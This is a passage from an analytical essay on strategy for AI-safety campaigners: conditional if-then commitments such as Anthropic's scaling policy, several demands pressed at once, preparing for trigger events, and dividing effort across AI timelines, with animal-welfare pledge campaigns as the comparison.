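Both results come from artificial settings, and the second measures public opinion of a group rather than what a company will concede. But both indicate that threats and tactics help moderates, and neither gives much reason to think a large demand does so by itself.

PauseAI combines a very large demand with mild tactics, and that combination did not help moderates in the second set of experiments. The reaction to Amodei's proposals fits that result. Protesters in San Francisco called for a ban on superintelligence two weeks before he asked for a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Sacks still attacked his plan as a scheme to protect large companies.

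Campaigners can't sensibly get the effect by copying the experiments' radical tactics, which included property destruction and violence. Da Rui and Fournes expect any association with violence to destroy their movement's legitimacy unless they respond quickly, and they refuse to ally with groups that advocate it. Hunger strikes and daily protests outside a company's offices are more disruptive than an occasional march and carry less of that risk, but neither experiment shows whether they would be enough to produce the effect.

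## Conditional, overlapping and hedged campaign plans

A campaigner may doubt both that she has time to escalate her demands in steps and that any company will accept a large demand. In that case, she can ask for a promise that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability, or join other groups in pressing several demands at once. She can also build an organisation that is ready to act when an accident happens, or divide her effort between plans for early and late transformative AI.

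### Promises that take effect later

An if-then commitment requires little of a company when it signs and much more if a stated event happens. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Karnofsky, gives the general form as "If an AI model has capability X", followed by what the company must then do to reduce the risk. Unlike the chief executives' offers to pause if their rivals do, an if-then commitment depends on what a company's own model can do, so it can bind the company even if nobody else acts.

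Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) is an early argument for a conditional pause. He wrote that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but that many people saw the danger differently. Some thought it far-fetched, some expected companies to solve the problems in time, and some cared most about keeping the United States ahead. He thought all of them should be able to support a pause under stated conditions. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary gives up nothing by agreeing to stop if it appears. Once people agreed to prepare for a pause, they could revise the conditions later.

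He also feared that demanding an immediate pause would produce a partial one. If governments banned large training runs but left companies free to build chips and improve algorithms, progress could be extremely fast once the ban ended. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

Other companies quickly adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) count 11 that have done so, and say that these frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

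Anthropic's commitment also changed what the company did at least once. In May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making the models harder to trick into giving such help, because that work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He had joined Anthropic by then and worked on the policy, so he is not a neutral judge. But the example is specific, and the protections took staff time and annoyed some customers.

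#### Why a company can rewrite the condition

A company that can amend its own promise will never pay more to keep it than it would cost to change it. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion, rewriting the policy would cost $1 billion in lost trust, and the company sees a 20% chance that the condition for pausing will arise. If the company had to keep its promise, its expected cost would be $2 billion. Because it would rewrite the policy instead of pausing, its expected cost is only $200 million.

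Rewriting a commitment is also easier before its condition arises, when the company can present the change as a general improvement and has no dangerous model to explain. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within about two years. The company would then have needed to protect its models from theft by governments, and he saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He opposed Anthropic pausing alone. He also thought that waiting until the last possible moment would teach other companies that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient.

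Anthropic had already loosened the wording. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company relax its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, while the second version let it do so if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still considered the promise binding. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told him to hold the company to it.

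An if-then commitment can also bias the assessment that triggers it. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, and Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. The evidence may also be inconclusive. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on the stronger protections, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

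Campaigners could reduce these problems by demanding an outside evaluator to judge when a model has crossed the threshold, and a notice period, which would make it less useful for a company to rewrite its policy early. If the old policy had required a year's notice of any weakening, the February 2026 change would not have taken effect until February 2027, and the old rule on "dramatic acceleration" would still have applied this autumn, when Cotra thinks Anthropic crossed that threshold. But Anthropic could have used its exception for reckless competitors, so the notice period would have to cover exceptions too.

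Karnofsky concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. That is sensible for a company trying to improve its safeguards, but it rules out the most important use of an if-then commitment, which is to stop a company that can't meet the target.

If the condition were set in law, the company could not rewrite it on its own. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the EU AI Act, suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards restrictions on development above certain capabilities. According to Karnofsky, as of February 2026 no regulation had come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

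### Several asks at once

Campaigners can save time by campaigning for the next change before a company has delivered the last, as animal groups did with eggs and broilers. Suppose a movement wants three changes, and each takes two years to win a pledge and ten more to deliver, as with American cage-free eggs. Completing each change before starting the next would take 36 years, while starting each campaign once the previous pledge is won would take 16.

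| Plan | Three asks, egg campaign's pace | Three asks, one year to win and six months to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for each delivery | 36 years | 4.5 years |
| Start the next ask after each pledge | 16 years | 3.5 years |
| Press all three from the start | 12 years | 1.5 years |

The last column is a guess at the pace of a fast AI campaign. Starting the next campaign after each pledge saves egg campaigners 20 years but saves AI campaigners only one, because egg producers have to build barns to keep their pledges and AI companies don't. To save much more, AI campaigners would have to make all their demands at the same time. The easy wins would then come too late to train organisers or make the company more receptive to the hard demand. That demand would be no more likely to succeed than if campaigners had made it first, so they would gain only the easy wins.

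Different groups can share the work. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme, which they call a practitioner's heuristic rather than a law, from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer. Moyer argued in 2001 that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once and tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others. Citizens make a concern seem normal, reformers draft policy and brief officials, rebels force the issue into public view through defiance, and change agents organise the public. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent and avoids being mistaken for a rebel.

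The objection comes from the cage-free campaigns, whose organisers credited their speed partly to the main groups agreeing on one issue. Suppose two groups can each do $20 million of damage to a company. One asks for a safety policy that costs $5 million, and the other asks for a delay that costs $30 million. The company publishes the policy and ignores the second group. If both groups had demanded the delay, the company would have faced $40 million of damage and given in. But if the delay cost $100 million, even their combined threat would fail, while campaigning separately would at least win the policy.

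Agreeing on one ask therefore matters most when the groups' combined leverage is just enough to win it. American egg campaigners were probably in that position in 2015. AI campaigners, whose largest march drew 300 people, are probably far from able to force a company into a long pause, even if they all demand one, so they lose little by asking for different things.

Separate groups can also make a more credible offer to a company that fears later demands. A group that wants only outside evaluators can promise to stop campaigning once the company admits them, and keep that promise, while another group continues to call for a pause. But the company may not distinguish between the groups, and may conclude that no concession will end the campaigns against it.

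A company or government can also grant the least demanding request and claim to have dealt with the problem. Karnofsky recognised in 2023 that governments might treat voluntary policies as sufficient, but he thought the risk worth taking because politicians who wanted stricter rules would treat the companies' policies as a minimum. He also thought that without such politicians, the policies might be the best available. California's law fits the second part of that prediction better than the first, since it made companies publish their frameworks but didn't require any of them to stop.

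### Preparing for an accident nobody can schedule

PauseAI expects a trigger event to do what a small movement can't do by itself. The idea comes from *This Is an Uprising* (2016) by Mark and Paul Engler. According to *Living On The Cusp Of A Whirlwind*, the book defines a trigger event as a "highly publicized, shocking incident" that exposes a serious problem to the public. The essay's example is the murder of George Floyd, which set off the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests.

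Common Dreams (2016), reviewing the book, adds that drama often matters more than numbers. Its example is the American suffragist Alice Paul, who left an organisation that held mass marches, began a smaller and more dramatic campaign, and won. This is encouraging for a group as small as PauseAI, although one successful campaign is weak evidence of how often the method works.

One study that da Rui and Fournes cite gives some support to their view that a group has to organise before the event. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign, with people who had applied and then withdrawn. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went were mainly distinguished by knowing other participants and having organised before. Groups can't build these friendships and this experience in the week after an accident.

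#### A waiting time in place of a cycle length

Under this plan, how long a campaign takes depends mainly on when the next accident happens. Suppose trigger events come at random, on average once every two years, and the chance that transformative AI has not arrived halves every four years. An organisation that is ready now has a 74% chance of seeing a trigger event before transformative AI arrives. If the organisation needs two years to prepare, the chance falls to 53%. If the chance that transformative AI has not arrived halves every year instead, the figures are 42% and 10%.

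Preparation time is therefore the part campaigners can control, and it matters more as the deadline gets closer. Fournes is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times its resources, though he gave this estimate while asking for money. If the median AI timeline is one year, even that would probably be too slow.

Waiting also costs money. PauseAI estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to expand in every area. If trigger events occur at random, on average once every two years, a group with exactly two years of funding has a 37% chance of running out of money before the first one. Funders may find it hard to tell a group that is ready and waiting from one that is achieving nothing.

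Campaigners did not have to wait long for openings in 2026. They had several after July but won none of the constraints they had asked for, so the harder problem was using the openings. PauseAI had tried its rapid-response system once by then, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Volunteers said its message helped them explain the news to people they knew, which is a much smaller result than changing a law.

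Da Rui and Fournes list five things that a pause needs: visible public support, agreement among experts and officials, political will in several major governments, a technical plan ready to carry out, and the ability to turn an event into action. PauseAI works on public support, political will and responding to events, and relies mostly on others for the rest. If an accident happens before anyone has drafted rules for monitoring data centres, governments will have no agreement to sign, even if the protests are large.

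The movement also can't choose what the new arrivals want. By the Englers' definition, activity after a trigger event spreads beyond any one organisation's control. PauseAI can withdraw its name from a chapter that changes the message, but it has no such power over strangers who join a protest. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less concerned about extinction than about other problems with AI. Around 200 people a month were already applying to volunteer with the federation, more than it could take in. After a serious accident it might attract thousands, and their main demand might be about jobs or data centres.

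### Dividing effort between early and late dates

Campaigners can plan for more than one AI timeline. Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines gives a way to divide effort among them. For each possible date, one multiplies the probability that AI arrives then by the good a plan would do in that case, which the note calls "leverage", and adds up the results.

It uses three scenarios for when AI fully automates AI research. For each, its two authors estimated the chance of a near-best future if AI doesn't take over, as a measure of how much preventing a takeover would be worth.

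| AI research automated by the end of | Likely setting | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A current leading American company; no binding international agreement | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | Probably the United States; other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | The United States and China about equally likely to lead | 0.14 | 0.043 |

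The 2035 scenario does best because a few people are more likely to seize power if AI arrives very early, and authoritarian governments have more influence if it arrives late. A plan therefore has to reduce the risk of a takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 scenario to be equally valuable. The authors doubt these numbers and care more about the method. They say that the same exercise on a different day might have put 2027 first.

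Suppose a quick campaign reduces the risk only in the 2027 scenario, and a slow one reduces it by the same amount but only in the two later scenarios. If a campaigner gives the scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the slow campaign is worth about 4% more than the quick one on the first author's figures and about 30% more on the second's. With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the slow campaign has to reduce the risk by about twice as much as the quick one to be worth the same. So a campaigner who takes the November forecasts seriously should favour quick campaigns, but she would need to be very confident in those forecasts to abandon slow ones.

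The same reasoning leads to different advice for workers and funders. According to the note, experienced people who can start immediately have the most effect if AI arrives soon, since nobody can train many replacements by 2027. Money has more effect nearer 2035, when more organisations will be able to use it. The authors think their community's resources have grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, they would grow to between two and six times their size over the eight years between the first two scenarios.

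A slow campaign against AI companies may have to change targets, because by 2035 a government could be running the leading project. A government has no customers to lose and little need to fear a boycott. The leader may also be in China, where Western campaigners have few contacts. A group planning a slow campaign should therefore choose work that would still be useful if the target changed, such as training organisers, getting standards into law or building links with groups in Asia. The note adds that campaigners can't always put off such work until they know which scenario they are in.

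Dividing effort between quick and slow demands works better across a movement than inside a small group. If one campaign costs $1 million a year, as the Rainforest Action Network found, a group with $600,000 that splits its money between the two will probably fund neither properly.

### Animal pledges with late deadlines

Animal advocates face the same problem with pledges that companies don't have to meet until the 2030s. Some think that pledges due after transformative AI arrives will do nothing for hens. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that either AI progress slows down or the world changes so radically that factory farming won't survive in its present form. Harris's *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* urges advocates to change their strategies now.

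How much value a pledge loses when its deadline is later depends heavily on the AI forecast. Suppose a pledge helps hens only from its due date until AI transforms farming. If the median forecast for that transformation is four years from the end of 2026, a pledge due at the end of 2032 is worth half as much as the same pledge due at the end of 2028. If the median is twenty years, it is worth only 13% less. An advocate who expects the transformation soon should therefore accept a smaller change if it comes four years earlier, while one who expects it late should usually wait for the larger change.

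Hazo, in *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, compares demands by how soon animals benefit. Switching to slower-growing chickens may take the longest, because breeders have to raise several generations of parent birds before they can supply more of these chickens to farmers. Converting barns to cage-free can take months or years. A machine that stuns birds more humanely can help as soon as a slaughterhouse installs it, and one slaughterhouse serves many farms. Hazo suggests the animal movement might do better to think of itself as betting on longer timelines, and to move some effort towards faster changes.

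A commenter who works on corporate commitments replied that the delays are shorter than they look. Breeders have already built up stocks of slower-growing birds for the companies that signed the Better Chicken Commitment, so expanding supply now takes a year or two. Many companies with 2025 cage-free deadlines began changing their purchasing as soon as they pledged. Advocates have also started agreeing on shorter milestones with companies such as the food manufacturer Kewpie in Asia. The commenter still considered commitments a good bet, both for these reasons and because campaigns make advocacy groups more skilled.

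AI campaigners can copy the shorter milestones. They could ask a company to admit evaluators within one month, let them publish findings within three, and accept their decision on the next training run within six, rather than ask it to promise full safeguards by 2029. If advanced AI arrives in the fourth month, the campaigners will at least have won inspections, though not the power to stop the run.
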